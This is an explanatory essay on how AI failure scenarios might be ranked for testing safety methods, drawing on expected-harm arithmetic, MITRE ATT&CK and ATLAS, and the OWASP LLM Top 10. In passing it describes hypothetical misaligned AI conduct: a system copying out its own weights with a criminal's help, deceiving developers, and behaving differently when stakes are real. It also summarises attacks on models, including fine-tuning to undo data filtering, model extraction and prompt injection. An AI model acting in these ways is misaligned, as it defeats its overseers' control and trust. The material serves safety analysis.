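# Which AI failure scenarios to test safety methods against, and why there is no agreed ranking

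## What it takes to rank AI failure scenarios

Developers of advanced AI use many safety methods to make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. For example, they remove dangerous material from a model's training text, train the model to refuse certain requests, or monitor its behavior in use. No method protects against everything. To judge whether a method is worth using, or which of two methods deserves more work, developers must first decide which failures to protect against and how much each one matters. Aviation and nuclear power have long accident records and official limits to help with that decision. Accident records for advanced AI are short, and researchers, companies and regulators have not agreed on how to rank the failures.

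Whether a method appears to work can depend on that decision. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of filtering a language model's training text. The researchers used a list of suspicious keywords to remove biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. In one version, for part of the data, a small classifier rechecked the documents that the keywords had flagged. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, also called weights, that hold what a model has learned) on the remaining text. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can train the model further, including on the subject the developer left out. The researchers attacked their models with this kind of training. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about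 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text.

That is a strong result against one kind of attacker. But O'Brien and colleagues also tested the models on 1,000 questions written by another model, each supplied with a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models read the passages and answered well, much as unfiltered models did, and an AI agent with a web search tool can likewise look up what was filtered out of its training data. Filtering also seems to do little about a model's tendencies. When other teams filtered out toxic text, their models sometimes became less robust to certain attacks. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, and fails for habits such as toxicity or readiness to comply with a harmful request. So someone who fears retrained open models has much more reason to value filtering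 than someone who fears a badly behaved agent, and they could not settle which risk deserves the money by running more experiments on the same models.

It is hard to judge even how much the weakness matters without considering the scenario. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find the dangerous passage, the attacker could have used the tool directly, so the model adds little.

### Scenarios, cases and threat models

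A failure scenario is an account of how an AI system, or people using it, could cause serious harm, such as a small group without much training using a model to make a pathogen. A failure case is a concrete, testable instance of a scenario, which researchers use to evaluate a safety method. The 1,000 questions with their passages are one such case. One scenario can have many cases, and a method may pass some and fail others. For example, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) covers three common remedies for models that begin to misbehave broadly after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The remedies appeared to work under standard tests, but the same broad misbehaviour came back in contexts resembling the original bad examples (or, for one remedy, the prompt used in the remedy itself).

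A threat model is a stated set of assumptions about what could cause harm, by what route and with what abilities. In the fine-tuning test above, the attacker has the weights, about 300 million tokens of suitable text and two high-end graphics processors for some 17 hours. Other writers use the term more loosely. *Threat Models (AI)*, a page on the AI risk discussion forum LessWrong, defines a threat model as a story of how a particular risk plays out. It also cites a stricter definition from the researcher Rohin Shah, which combines an account of how people come to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as people across a wide range of tasks) with an account of how it then leads to catastrophe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that threat modelling in cybersecurity means finding threats *to* a system,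 while people who work on the most capable AI sometimes use the term for threats the system poses to others.

Misuse means people deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, distinguishes the two by whether the user or the AI is the adversary. Its definition of misalignment is narrower, since the system must cause the harm knowingly. The paper adds mistakes, where the system does not realise that its output will cause harm, and structural risks, which arise among many people, organisations and AI systems with no single one at fault.

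The distinction between misuse and misalignment matters in practice because researchers have mostly built separate defences for each, as *Constitutional adapters* (2026) observes. The paper also provides evidence that one method can help with both. It trains small add-ons for a model on synthetic text written around a set of principles. These add-ons helped the model resist users' attempts to talk it out of its rules and do better on tests of misalignment.

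### Lists, taxonomies and rankings

The LessWrong page lists about a hundred posts, including well-known stories of AI takeover, a literature review, and a piece on whether a prion disease of deer will spread to humans. The list helps readers find scenarios, but a post's position on it doesn't indicate how much its scenario matters.

A taxonomy sorts scenarios into categories, which takes more work but can reveal gaps. Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier risk researchers that a taxonomy may give a misleading sense of completeness where data are missing. Shah and colleagues call their four areas "not a categorization" because the areas overlap and leave things out. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the company, which would be both misuse and misalignment. They chose the areas to group scenarios that call for similar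 defences.

Ranking AI failure scenarios requires a criterion for ordering them, which neither a longer list nor a finer taxonomy supplies. The distinction between cataloguing and ranking also applies in network security, whose shared catalogue of observed attack techniques, ATT&CK, is the usual model for what AI lacks.

### Expected harm and the value of a method

Risk analysts have a standard starting point. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, describe a risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. For a single scenario with probability p and severity s, multiplying the two gives the expected harm:

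expected harm = p × s

TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page of an engineering textbook, uses the same product and notes that its unit depends on the units of its factors. If p is a probability per year and s is an amount in euros, expected harm is measured in euros per year.

A safety method removes some share r of the harm in each scenario, and r is usually different from one scenario to the next. The value of the method is then the sum over all scenarios:

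value of a method = Σ (p × s × r)

In an invented example, scenario A has a probability of 10% and a loss of 100, so its expected harm is 10. Scenario B has a probability of 1% and a loss of 5,000, so its expected harm is 50. Method M removes 50% of the harm in A and 2% of the harm in B, which reduces total expected harm by 5 + 1 = 6. Method N removes 5% of the harm in A and 20% of the harm in B, which reduces it by 0.5 + 10 = 10.5, so N is better on these numbers.

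If the probability of B is 0.1% and everything else stays the same, B's expected harm falls to 5, M is worth 5.1 and N is worth only 1.5. If p is the probability of B, M is worth 5 + 100p and N is worth 0.5 + 1,000p. The order switches where these are equal, which is when 900p = 4.5, or p = 0.5%.

| Probability of B | Value of M | Value of N | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 10.5 | N |
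| 0.5% | 5.5 | 5.5 | equal |
| 0.1% | 5.1 | 1.5 | M |

Informed people easily differ by a factor of ten about the probability of a rare event with no track record, so their estimates for scenario B could fall on either side of 0.5%. Two of them could therefore fund different methods even if they agreed about everything in scenario A and every experiment on M and N. Disagreement about severity has the same effect. If the loss in B is 10,000, the choice between methods switches at a probability of 0.25%.

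B has the larger expected harm once its probability exceeds 0.2%, because 0.2% of 5,000 is 10. Between 0.2% and 0.5%, B is the more important scenario, but M is still the better method, even though it does little against B. Choosing a method therefore requires the actual probabilities and harms, and r, not just a correct ranking of scenarios.

The scenarios in the sum also must not overlap, or it counts the same harm twice. And the shares of two methods can't simply be added when a developer uses both. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, and found that each covered weaknesses of the other. But an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the relevant passage got through every defence they tried.

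### Most likely, most harmful, most reducible

People who say one failure "matters most" may mean any of three things. We can add a scenario C to the example, with a probability of 2% and a loss of 1,000, and assume that a third method removes 90% of it.

| Scenario | Probability | Loss if it happens | Expected harm | Largest share a method removes | Expected harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
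| A | 10% | 100 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| B | 1% | 5,000 | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| C | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 90% | 18 |

A is the most likely, B the most harmful and C the most reducible. Cost aside, the last column is the relevant one for someone choosing where to put the next year of safety work, so they would rank C first. Someone planning for emergencies would reasonably focus on B.

In practice, authors mix these grounds, often without saying so. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their plan because they expect severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than from misuse or misalignment, and because ordinary safety engineering can reduce it further. They leave out structural risks because an AI developer can do little about them alone. Such risks often call for new norms or institutions. Both choices are sensible for a company's technical plan, but a government would be mistaken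 to read it as a ranking of dangers, because the difficulty of reducing a risk is not evidence that the risk is unimportant.

Hospitals rank possible failures with explicit scores, and there too the most frequent failure may not rank first. *Introducing a change in hospital policy using FMEA methodology*, a study of how potassium chloride solutions are handled, multiplies three scores for each failure: how often it occurs, how severe its effects are and how hard it is to detect. Staff reluctance to adopt new practices had the top frequency score, 10, but a total of 120. A limited choice of concentrations scored 9 for both frequency and difficulty of detection, and its total was 405, above the hospital's cut-off of 300.

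### Catastrophes that nobody can count

Such scoring works best where staff have seen the failures before. In *Applying HFMEA to reduce the incidence of puerperal infection after cesarean section*, a team scored probability and severity from 1 to 4 each and treated a product of 8 or more as high risk. "Frequent" meant several times within one year and "rare" once within 5 to 30 years, so the categories rest on something like a base rate, the number of times an event has happened in a known number of comparable situations. Under this scheme, a frequent failure of moderate severity scores 8 and counts as high risk, while a rare catastrophic one scores 4 and does not. That may be defensible on a maternity ward, where the team counted an outbreak infecting more than five people as catastrophic. It would be a poor way to rank AI scenarios, because the worst outcome can count for only four times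 as much as the mildest, whereas the loss from B in the example above is fifty times the loss from A.

The larger difficulty is that the worst AI scenarios have no base rate, and developers can't wait for one. If B's true probability were 0.5% per year, it would take about 600 years to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and the AI systems at the end of that period would have little in common with those at the start. Shah and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which developers have to prepare for severe harms before there is clear evidence of the abilities that would cause them.

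Researchers test with harmless proxies that they hope behave like the dangerous thing. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing set of multiple-choice questions on harmless biology related to biological threats, rather than asking a model to design a weapon. Picking the longest of the four answers gave 46% correct, where blind guessing would give 25%, so they discarded the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. Using the scores to judge the danger still requires inferring whether exam knowledge leads to practical help, and whether that help leads to an attack that somebody tries and completes.

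Shah and colleagues also rely on proxies. They reason that if a company's own testers cannot get a model to do proxy harm, outsiders presumably cannot get it to do real harm. They call this argument naive, mainly because a determined attacker may put in far more effort than the testers, and they would compensate by giving the testers advantages such as full knowledge of the defences. A proxy test run this way can provide good evidence about r, and some evidence about what a model would let an attacker do. It provides very little evidence about how many people will try, or how often a system will develop aims of its own, which are large parts of p.

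Kaplan and Garrick still offer a way to talk about p. They use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence, which they calibrate with a lottery in which one coupon is drawn from a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Giving scenario B a probability of 1% means being as confident that it will happen as that the coupon drawn will be one of ten named in advance. At 0.1%, only one coupon is named. Methods M and N disagree only about which of these two probabilities B should have. Surveys of experts collect figures of this kind, as in the Delphi study in which 272 experts judged AI risks over repeated rounds. These figures are useful, but they are measures of belief, and surveying more experts would not turn them into frequencies.

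### What the list leaves out

Kaplan and Garrick also had reservations about the product p × s, because it equates a rare disaster with a common nuisance whenever their products match. They considered the two "clearly not the same thing at all". They wanted the whole curve of possible losses and their probabilities, since expected harm is only the average. This is a fair objection for AI, especially where a loss would be permanent. Expected harm is still the most convenient way to compare methods, provided that severe scenarios are also reported separately.

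Kaplan and Garrick also worried about scenarios that nobody has thought of. Critics of an earlier American study of reactor accidents had complained that no finite list can cover the infinite ways to fail. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding an "other" category to the list and asking what probability it should have, given that nothing in it has happened yet. Advanced AI is so new that the absence of such failures so far is weak evidence that they are unlikely. The "other" category may well have a high probability, and no one can measure r for it. If anything, this favours methods that do not depend on the details of a scenario, though it is hard to test how far a method generalises.

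The most systematic recent account of these gaps is the review by Ziosi and colleagues, hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It lists the unsolved problems at each stage of risk management for frontier AI, its term for the most capable general-purpose systems. One open problem in finding scenarios is how to identify events without historical precedent. Databases of past AI incidents are of limited help because many rely on voluntary reports, so they tend to contain incidents that drew public attention, which are not necessarily the most probable or most severe.

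The review is, if anything, less encouraging about setting priorities. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability at which a model must have extra safeguards. These thresholds are a proxy for risk and don't measure how likely or severe the harm would be. There is no relevant historical data on loss of control over an AI system. Discrimination and other harms to people's rights are hard to quantify, and Ziosi and colleagues doubt that they can be measured on the same scale as, say, economic losses from cyberattacks. They also leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole system unacceptable even if its other risks are acceptable. The review deliberately proposes no solutions, but it suggests who should work on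 each problem.

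## How enterprise network security got a shared list of attack techniques

ATT&CK is a public catalogue of techniques that attackers have used against computer networks. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains it. Its main part covers enterprise networks, meaning the computers, accounts and cloud services that an organisation runs for its own work. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes how MITRE built the catalogue and decides what to include.

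### From an internal exercise to a public catalogue

In 2010 MITRE set up a research environment called FMX, for Fort Meade eXperiment, in a working part of its own corporate network. The researchers assumed an intruder was already inside, and they looked for ways to detect intruders sooner. They held regular exercises in which an attacking team imitated known intruders and a defending team searched data from the network's sensors. They measured success mainly by how well the defenders detected documented attacker behavior, so they needed that behavior documented in a form both teams could use.

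In a 2023 Help Net Security interview, *MITRE ATT&CK project leader on why the framework remains vital*, project leader Adam Pennington explained how the need for a shared list of attack techniques became obvious. During an exercise in 2013, observers noticed that the attacking team was not behaving like real attackers. They asked it to change its approach, but they had no common vocabulary for explaining what they wanted. So they took real attack data from honeypots, decoy systems that attract intruders, and had both teams plan around it. The exercise ended with an Excel spreadsheet of intrusion techniques.

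The first ATT&CK model dates from September 2013 and mainly covered Windows networks. MITRE released it publicly in May 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics, and later added other operating systems, mobile phones, cloud services and industrial control systems. Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). It also describes 57 attack campaigns against these networks. The newly added campaigns include an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

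MITRE also still revises the categories. It originally had a single tactic for stealing data, Exfiltration. It later made Collection a separate tactic, because gathering data and sending it out happen at different times and defenders can detect them in different places. In April 2026, MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment.

Until 2019 the tactics mostly described the theft of information and did not cover attacks that destroy data or stop a system from working. MITRE added a tactic called Impact that year, after a rise in ransomware (software that encrypts a victim's files for payment), disk wiping and similar attacks. A catalogue built from incidents can therefore lag behind a new kind of harm. Network defenders could tolerate this delay because their organisations survived the early attacks and reported them.

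### Tactics, techniques and procedures

ATT&CK describes an attack at three levels. A tactic is the attacker's immediate aim, a technique is a means of achieving it, and a procedure is the exact way a particular attacker has carried out the technique. Strom and colleagues give the example of ipconfig.exe, a small program included with Windows that displays a computer's network settings. Technicians use it to fix connections, but it also helps intruders learn where they are in a network.

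| Level | In this example |
|---|---|
| Tactic | Discovery: learn about the system and its network |
| Technique | System Network Configuration Discovery |
| Procedure | Run ipconfig.exe |

An intruder can get the same information with a command in PowerShell, the Windows scripting tool. This is a different procedure for the same technique, and a defender who only watches for ipconfig.exe will miss it. Defenders rarely know all the procedures in advance.

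Strom and colleagues deliberately chose the middle level. Broad models of an attack's life cycle list its phases, but a defender can't use them to work out what to look for on a particular machine. Databases of software flaws are specific, but they contain little about when or why an attacker would use a flaw. A technique is general enough to outlast a particular piece of malicious software and specific enough to connect to a defence.

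A technique is usually comparable to one step in an AI failure scenario, and most techniques do no harm by themselves. A procedure resembles a failure case. A test team can carry out a procedure on a real network and see whether the defences respond.

### The rule of observed use

Most entries come from public reports of intrusions by suspected "advanced persistent threat" groups, organised attackers who pursue chosen targets over a long time. Drawing on real incidents is meant to keep out techniques that are possible in theory but too difficult or not useful enough for attackers to use. When MITRE attributes a technique to a particular group, it cites public sources that readers can check and does not base the attribution on leaked or classified material.

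In practice the rule is looser than it sounds. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of the incidents that organisations discover never become public. A strict rule would throw away whatever those incidents could teach. They therefore distinguish four grades of evidence:

| Grade | What MITRE knows |
|---|---|
| Reported | Public sources describe real attackers using the technique |
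| Reported, non-public | Private sources describe its use, and public sources show that the technique exists |
| Underreported | Attackers are probably using it, but the evidence is circumstantial or too sensitive to share |
| Unreported | No source describes its use, though security researchers may have published it |

MITRE can accept a technique even if it is underreported or unreported. For an underreported technique, it considers how credible the source is. For an unreported one, it considers how useful the technique would be to attackers and how likely they are to adopt it. MITRE can reasonably forecast adoption because attackers have picked up published techniques before. Someone forecasting how a future AI system will misbehave has much less evidence to use.

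The number of techniques also depends on editorial choices, so a tactic with twice as many techniques as another isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. Strom and colleagues describe the process as much art as science. Process injection, or hiding malicious code inside a legitimate running program, has its own entry because many groups use it and it differs from related methods. SQL injection, or slipping commands to a database through a badly written web form, is also very common, but they put it under a broader technique, Exploit Public-Facing Application, because its variants don't need fundamentally different defences.

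### Finding gaps and comparing products

Defenders can check whether they could block, or at least detect, each technique in the catalogue. Strom and colleagues call this a defensive gap assessment. They suggest that organisations use the gaps to decide where to invest, and that they compare similar products against the same techniques before buying one. A test team can also use the techniques of one known group to imitate its attacks from beginning to end.

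Strom and colleagues warn against treating the result as a score out of 227. They call coverage of every technique "unrealistic" and say that ATT&CK is not a checklist of things to fix. Some techniques are also part of ordinary work. If technicians run ipconfig.exe all day, an alert each time would waste the analysts' attention, and it may be enough to keep a record. "Coverage" can mean that a company collects relevant data, raises an alert, blocks the attack or has tested that the block works, so two companies could claim the same percentage and have very different defences.

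ATT&CK also doesn't rank techniques by importance. As Strom and colleagues describe it, a technique's entry has fields for the systems it affects, the groups that have used it and the ways to detect or prevent it. It has no fields for how likely an attack is or how severe it would be, which are the p and s of expected harm. Counting techniques may not show which attackers are dangerous, either. For the AI company Anthropic, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used ATT&CK's headings to classify a year of AI-assisted attacks. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, they report patterns that challenge the assumption that the number of different techniques an attacker uses is a good measure of risk.

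MITRE has also used the catalogue to test commercial products since 2019, in a voluntary programme called ATT&CK Evaluations. MITRE publishes the results without ranking the vendors, but vendors use them in advertising. Microsoft claimed 100% protection coverage in the 2022 round, and Palo Alto Networks claimed 100% technique-level detection in the two rounds before 2025. A Forrester analyst quoted by SecurityWeek thought a vendor with a perfect score was probably showing selected results, using settings unrealistic for a customer's network, or treating the exercise as a competition.

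The programme has recently lost many of its participants. Techzine counted 30 vendors in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would not take part, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks confirmed the same on 12 September (Infosecurity Magazine, *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test*, 2025). SentinelOne (2025) said it wanted to prioritise its products and engineering, and Palo Alto Networks gave a similar reason. Commercial motives probably matter, since a vendor that has already advertised a perfect score has little to gain from another round. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* still argues for independent tests, because buyers often cannot see how a security product works.

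MITRE changed the detection part of its 2025 test to give more weight to precise alerts with useful context, so that a product gains less by raising an alert about everything. But a buyer can't use that round to compare three of the best-known vendors. The catalogue seems to be doing better than the tests. In February 2026 MITRE (2026) set up an independent advisory council to support the catalogue over the long term, and new versions have continued to appear.

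### A separate method for choosing priorities

In 2022, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which MITRE runs with industry partners, published a method for security teams to choose which ATT&CK techniques to defend against. Its *Top ATT&CK Techniques* calls defending against every technique "simply not practical". In accompanying notes, the Center points out that MITRE never intended ATT&CK to assign values to techniques, and admits that putting numbers on it is "a bit precarious".

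The method scores each technique on three components and combines them into one overall score. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Top Attack Technique Methodology* explains the components. Prevalence measures how often attackers have used a technique, with more weight on recent use. Each recorded use, or sighting, gets a weight w between 0 and 1 that depends on its age, and the sum is the raw score:

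raw prevalence = Σ w(age of sighting)

A sighting's weight stays at 1 for a chosen number of days, then declines to a chosen minimum. For example, suppose sightings from the last 100 days count fully and those from more than a year ago count one tenth. A technique with 50 sightings last month and 100 sightings two years ago then has a raw score of 50 + 10 = 60. A few techniques have far higher raw scores than the rest, so putting all the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 would push the others towards zero. To prevent this, the Center proposes a cutoff, such as the 90th percentile. Every technique above the cutoff gets a score of 1, and each of the others gets its raw score divided by the cutoff.

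A choke point is a technique through which many different attacks pass. Process injection is one, because many techniques can lead to it and many can follow. Defacing a website is not, since little usually follows. The choke point score is

choke point = w_b × u(techniques before) + w_a × u(techniques after)

Here u converts a count into a value that is 0 below a lower limit, 1 above an upper limit, and rises linearly in between. The weights w_b and w_a add up to 1, and by default a technique that comes before counts as much as one that comes after. MITRE's staff found the numbers by reading reports and judging which techniques came before and after each technique. The Center calls this part highly subjective.

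Actionability measures how much defenders can do about a technique. The Center counted publicly available detection rules and security controls for each one and applied the same kind of formula:

actionability = w_d × u(detections) + w_m × u(mitigations)

Detections above 100 and mitigations above 55 add nothing, partly because the collections contain duplicates. According to the calculator guide, *Understanding the Spreadsheet*, one mitigation is worth two detections by default. With lower limits of zero, the formula then becomes quite simple:

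actionability = (detections + 2 × mitigations) / 210

If a mitigation counts as much as two detections, a technique with 80 detections and 10 mitigations scores 100/210, or 0.48, and one with 30 of each scores 90/210, or 0.43. If a mitigation counts as much as three detections, the divisor becomes 265 and the scores become 0.42 and 0.45, which reverses the order. Records of past attacks don't determine that ratio, so someone has to choose it.

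Actionability plays a similar role to r, the share of harm that a safety method removes, so the method ranks techniques partly by how reducible they are. But actionability doesn't measure r, since ten detection rules for a technique may all fail against a careful attacker, while one good control may be enough. Including actionability also lowers the rank of hard problems. Rootkits, which hide malicious software deep in a system, have zero actionability because the collections had no detections or mitigations for them. The Center argues that defenders would get more from their effort elsewhere, though it concedes that some organisations care about rootkits as much as anything else.

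Prevalence gives a rough idea of p and actionability gives a rough idea of r, but none of the three components measures how much damage an attack does (s). Microsoft, a partner in the project, listed a metric for "Damage Impact" among the desirable improvements. Security teams may be able to tolerate this gap, because one technique can be a step in a trivial intrusion or a ruinous one, and stopping it helps in both cases. A method for AI scenarios would need to measure severity, because their possible losses differ so widely.

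The Center's web calculator also tailors its list of ten techniques to each user, based on their organisation's operating systems, security controls and monitoring. So even enterprise network security, which has a shared catalogue of techniques, has no single ranking of them. The Center published one list specifically for ransomware, after reviewing reports on 22 ransomware families and giving extra weight to techniques that appeared in many of them. In the version that CrowdStrike reproduced, the first two entries are encrypting the victim's data and preventing recovery, and process injection is tenth. The Center presents the list as a starting point and acknowledges that it used flawed inputs.

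### What 1.1 million sightings can show

The prevalence scores are based on an unusually large dataset, which according to Microsoft contains 1.1 million sightings of 184 techniques between April 2019 and July 2021. But the sightings do not give a base rate, because contributors could only supply attacks they had detected among their own customers.

More sightings of a technique may mean attackers used it more, or that products got better at detecting it. The Center could not tell which, because combining the contributors' data removed most of the context. Contributors also saw different things depending on their customers and where their sensors were. A sensor on an email server records a lot of phishing but misses much of what happens later inside the network.

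Labelling adds further error. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense gives an example in a later edition of the data, which covers over a million events from 26 months. When an attacker uses a stolen account to run a program through PowerShell, one analyst may record PowerShell scripting and another may record Valid Accounts, the technique of using genuine credentials. Both labels are correct, and the Center suggests recording both. Software also produced most of the labels without human review, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

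Despite these errors, defenders can be confident that attackers use a technique if it has thousands of sightings from several contributors. They can be much less confident that the fifth technique on the list is more common than the ninth. A technique without sightings may be rare, or it may just be hard to detect.

### Why 22 sources disagreed

Other organisations publish their own lists of common techniques. *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, which the research firm Cyentia Institute wrote with the security company Tidal Cyber, compared 22 public sources from 2022 and 2023. The researchers converted everything to one version of ATT&CK and removed duplicates. They found that 36% of the techniques and 85% of the sub-techniques appeared in none of the sources. A dozen or so techniques appeared in many more sources than the rest.

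The frequencies also varied widely, and Cyentia Institute attributes much of the variation to differences in what the sources could see, what they counted and how they reported it. Companies that manage security for clients or respond to incidents reported two to three times as many different techniques as sources that relied only on automatic sensor data or public information. Few sources covered what attackers do before they break in, probably because that activity leaves little trace on the victim's network.

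Even the most frequent technique depends on which stages of an attack are counted. Across all source types, the top three were Account Discovery, Command and Scripting Interpreter, and System Owner/User Discovery. For getting into a network and moving around inside it, Valid Accounts came first. Both findings can be true because an intruder may enter once with a stolen password and then look up accounts many times. A defender might still prefer to stop the use of the stolen password, even though the lookups are more frequent.

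The missing third of the catalogue is harder to interpret, because the comparison can't show why a technique is missing. Some of those techniques may be old, some may have come from researchers without any known attack, and others may be in regular use by attackers whom nobody caught. A defender who deleted the whole third from a test plan would be treating absence from the sources as evidence of safety. Still, the researchers could find this gap only because the sources used the same set of names.

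### The conditions behind the shared list

MITRE could wait for a technique to appear in practice before adding it to ATT&CK because attackers break into networks constantly, most victims survive, and investigators can examine what happened. It had to relax this standard for Linux and Mac systems, where there are fewer reports of persistent attackers than on Windows. For those systems, Strom and colleagues accept evidence from other kinds of attackers when the technique fits.

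Attackers also reuse their techniques. Pennington said in 2023 that behaviors from ATT&CK's first years were still appearing a decade later, even though the software, internet addresses and people had changed. An entry about a past intrusion therefore helps defenders against later ones. Many attacks on AI systems also reuse known techniques, which MITRE catalogues separately in ATLAS. It is much less clear that one AI model's failures will recur in a successor with different training and greater abilities.

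The rest of the list came from shared reports. Analysts, incident responders and authorised attack teams send MITRE what they have found, and MITRE selects from it and publishes a new version about every six months. Victims have reasons to keep quiet, but Strom and colleagues note that one can often describe a technique without revealing the sensitive details of an incident. A bank can disclose that intruders stole passwords from a computer's memory without disclosing whose accounts they reached. An AI company might find this harder if describing a failure revealed how to reproduce it or how the company's model works.

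Finally, defenders can repeat their tests. A team can run a harmless version of a procedure on its own network, check whether an alert appeared, change the defence and run the procedure again. Running ipconfig.exe in a test is the same action as running it in an attack, so the result is direct evidence about that defence. MITRE's product evaluations depend on this, as did the FMX exercises before the catalogue existed. A test of whether an AI system would deceive its developers gives less direct evidence, because the system may behave differently when the stakes are real.

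## Lists of attacks on AI systems

MITRE also maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems in the same format as ATT&CK. Intruders who want to reach a company's AI model often start with a phishing email or a stolen password, as other intruders do, so MITRE took most of the tactics from ATT&CK. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts, only two of the 16 tactics are new. The first, AI Model Access, concerns how much of the model an attacker can reach. Someone who holds the weights has more options than someone who can only send questions to a public service. The second, AI Attack Staging, covers preparation, such as training a copy of the model to practise on.

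### Which attacks ATLAS admits

In one ATLAS case from 2020, Microsoft's red team, a group that attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, targeted a machine-learning model that automatically granted or refused requests for cloud computing resources. Without touching the model's code, the team sent it enough queries to build a working copy. They searched the copy for inputs that it handled wrongly and sent those to the real model, which approved resources it should have refused.

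No criminal took part, so the exercise would not meet ATT&CK's usual standard of observed use by real attackers. ATLAS has a looser rule. MITRE (2023) describes it as drawing on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. In September 2025, MITRE added a "maturity" level to show how much evidence there is for a technique:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Feasible | Researchers have made the technique work in a research or academic setting |
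| Demonstrated | A red team or a demonstration has shown that it works on a realistic AI system |
| Realized | An attacker has used it in a real incident |

The lowest level is broader than the 2023 description because a laboratory result is enough. CyberDefenders slightly overstates the case studies by calling them "real attacks on real systems, not hypotheticals", since its guide's opening example is the Microsoft exercise.

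The looser rule makes sense because attacks on AI systems have a short history, and a defender who waited for each one to happen would often be too late. But it also means that MITRE has to include some techniques that attackers may never use. Users can now filter the catalogue by maturity, which *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) presents as a way to prioritise. The filter is of limited help because maturity reflects the evidence that a technique works or that someone has used it, and is not directly related to how much damage it does. MITRE cites an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system with losses of over $77 million, but a technique that petty fraudsters use every day would have the same "Realized" label.

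ATLAS has grown quickly. It launched in June 2021 with 30 techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). CyberDefenders counts about 101 techniques (about 170 with sub-techniques) and 57 case studies in the May 2026 release. In one project, sixteen companies, including JPMorganChase, Siemens and CrowdStrike, helped MITRE add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. The number of entries therefore depends on how much work contributors put in, as well as on what attackers do.

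### How OWASP orders its Top 10

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes short lists of the most serious security problems in software. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications covers programs built on large language models, such as customer service assistants, and unlike ATLAS, it ranks the problems it lists. The current edition, OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), appeared on 3 August.

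Earlier editions relied on the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. For 2026 the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm from AI. It built classifiers to sort the records by risk, and 6,639 had enough detail to be sorted, project co-founder Steve Wilson told the security company ReversingLabs. The practitioners' vote counted for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%, according to the software company Respan.

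Only the first two risks have the same rank as in the 2025 edition. The table combines the changes reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* and by Respan.

| Risk | 2025 | 2026 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Input makes the model behave in ways the developer did not intend |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | The application reveals confidential data |
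| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | The model has tools, permissions or freedom that let it do damage |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Uncontrolled use disrupts the service or runs up its costs |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Wrong but believable output influences a decision or an action |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it |

SC Media gives the other four. Supply chain risks are fourth, and the poisoning of data or models is fifth. Hidden context exposure, which OWASP used to call System Prompt Leakage, is eighth, and weaknesses in the databases that models search for relevant text are ninth.

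Prompt injection would not be in the top ten if risks were ranked by incident numbers alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, since a company has little reason to report an attack it blocked. But the same argument could justify a high rank for any risk with few incidents, and incident records can't show whether a risk is rare or well defended against.

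The vote and the records differ in the opposite direction on misinformation. It ranks only seventh, although it happens "more often than the vote assumes", according to OWASP's document as quoted by Invicti, another security company. The voters may underrate misinformation because it needs no attacker and most of them work on stopping attackers. But a database of harm from AI probably includes many wrong answers that did little damage. The incident counts don't give a base rate in either case, because nobody knows how many applications were running without an incident.

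The choice of a 75% weight for the vote can determine the order. In an invented example, risk X scores 1.0 in the vote and 0.2 in the incident data, and risk Y scores 0.7 and 0.8. If the vote counts for 75%, X gets 0.80 and Y gets about 0.73. If the two count equally, X gets 0.60 and Y gets 0.75. X ranks higher only if the vote counts for more than two thirds. The incident data can't be used to determine the right weight, because they are incomplete, which is why there is a vote.

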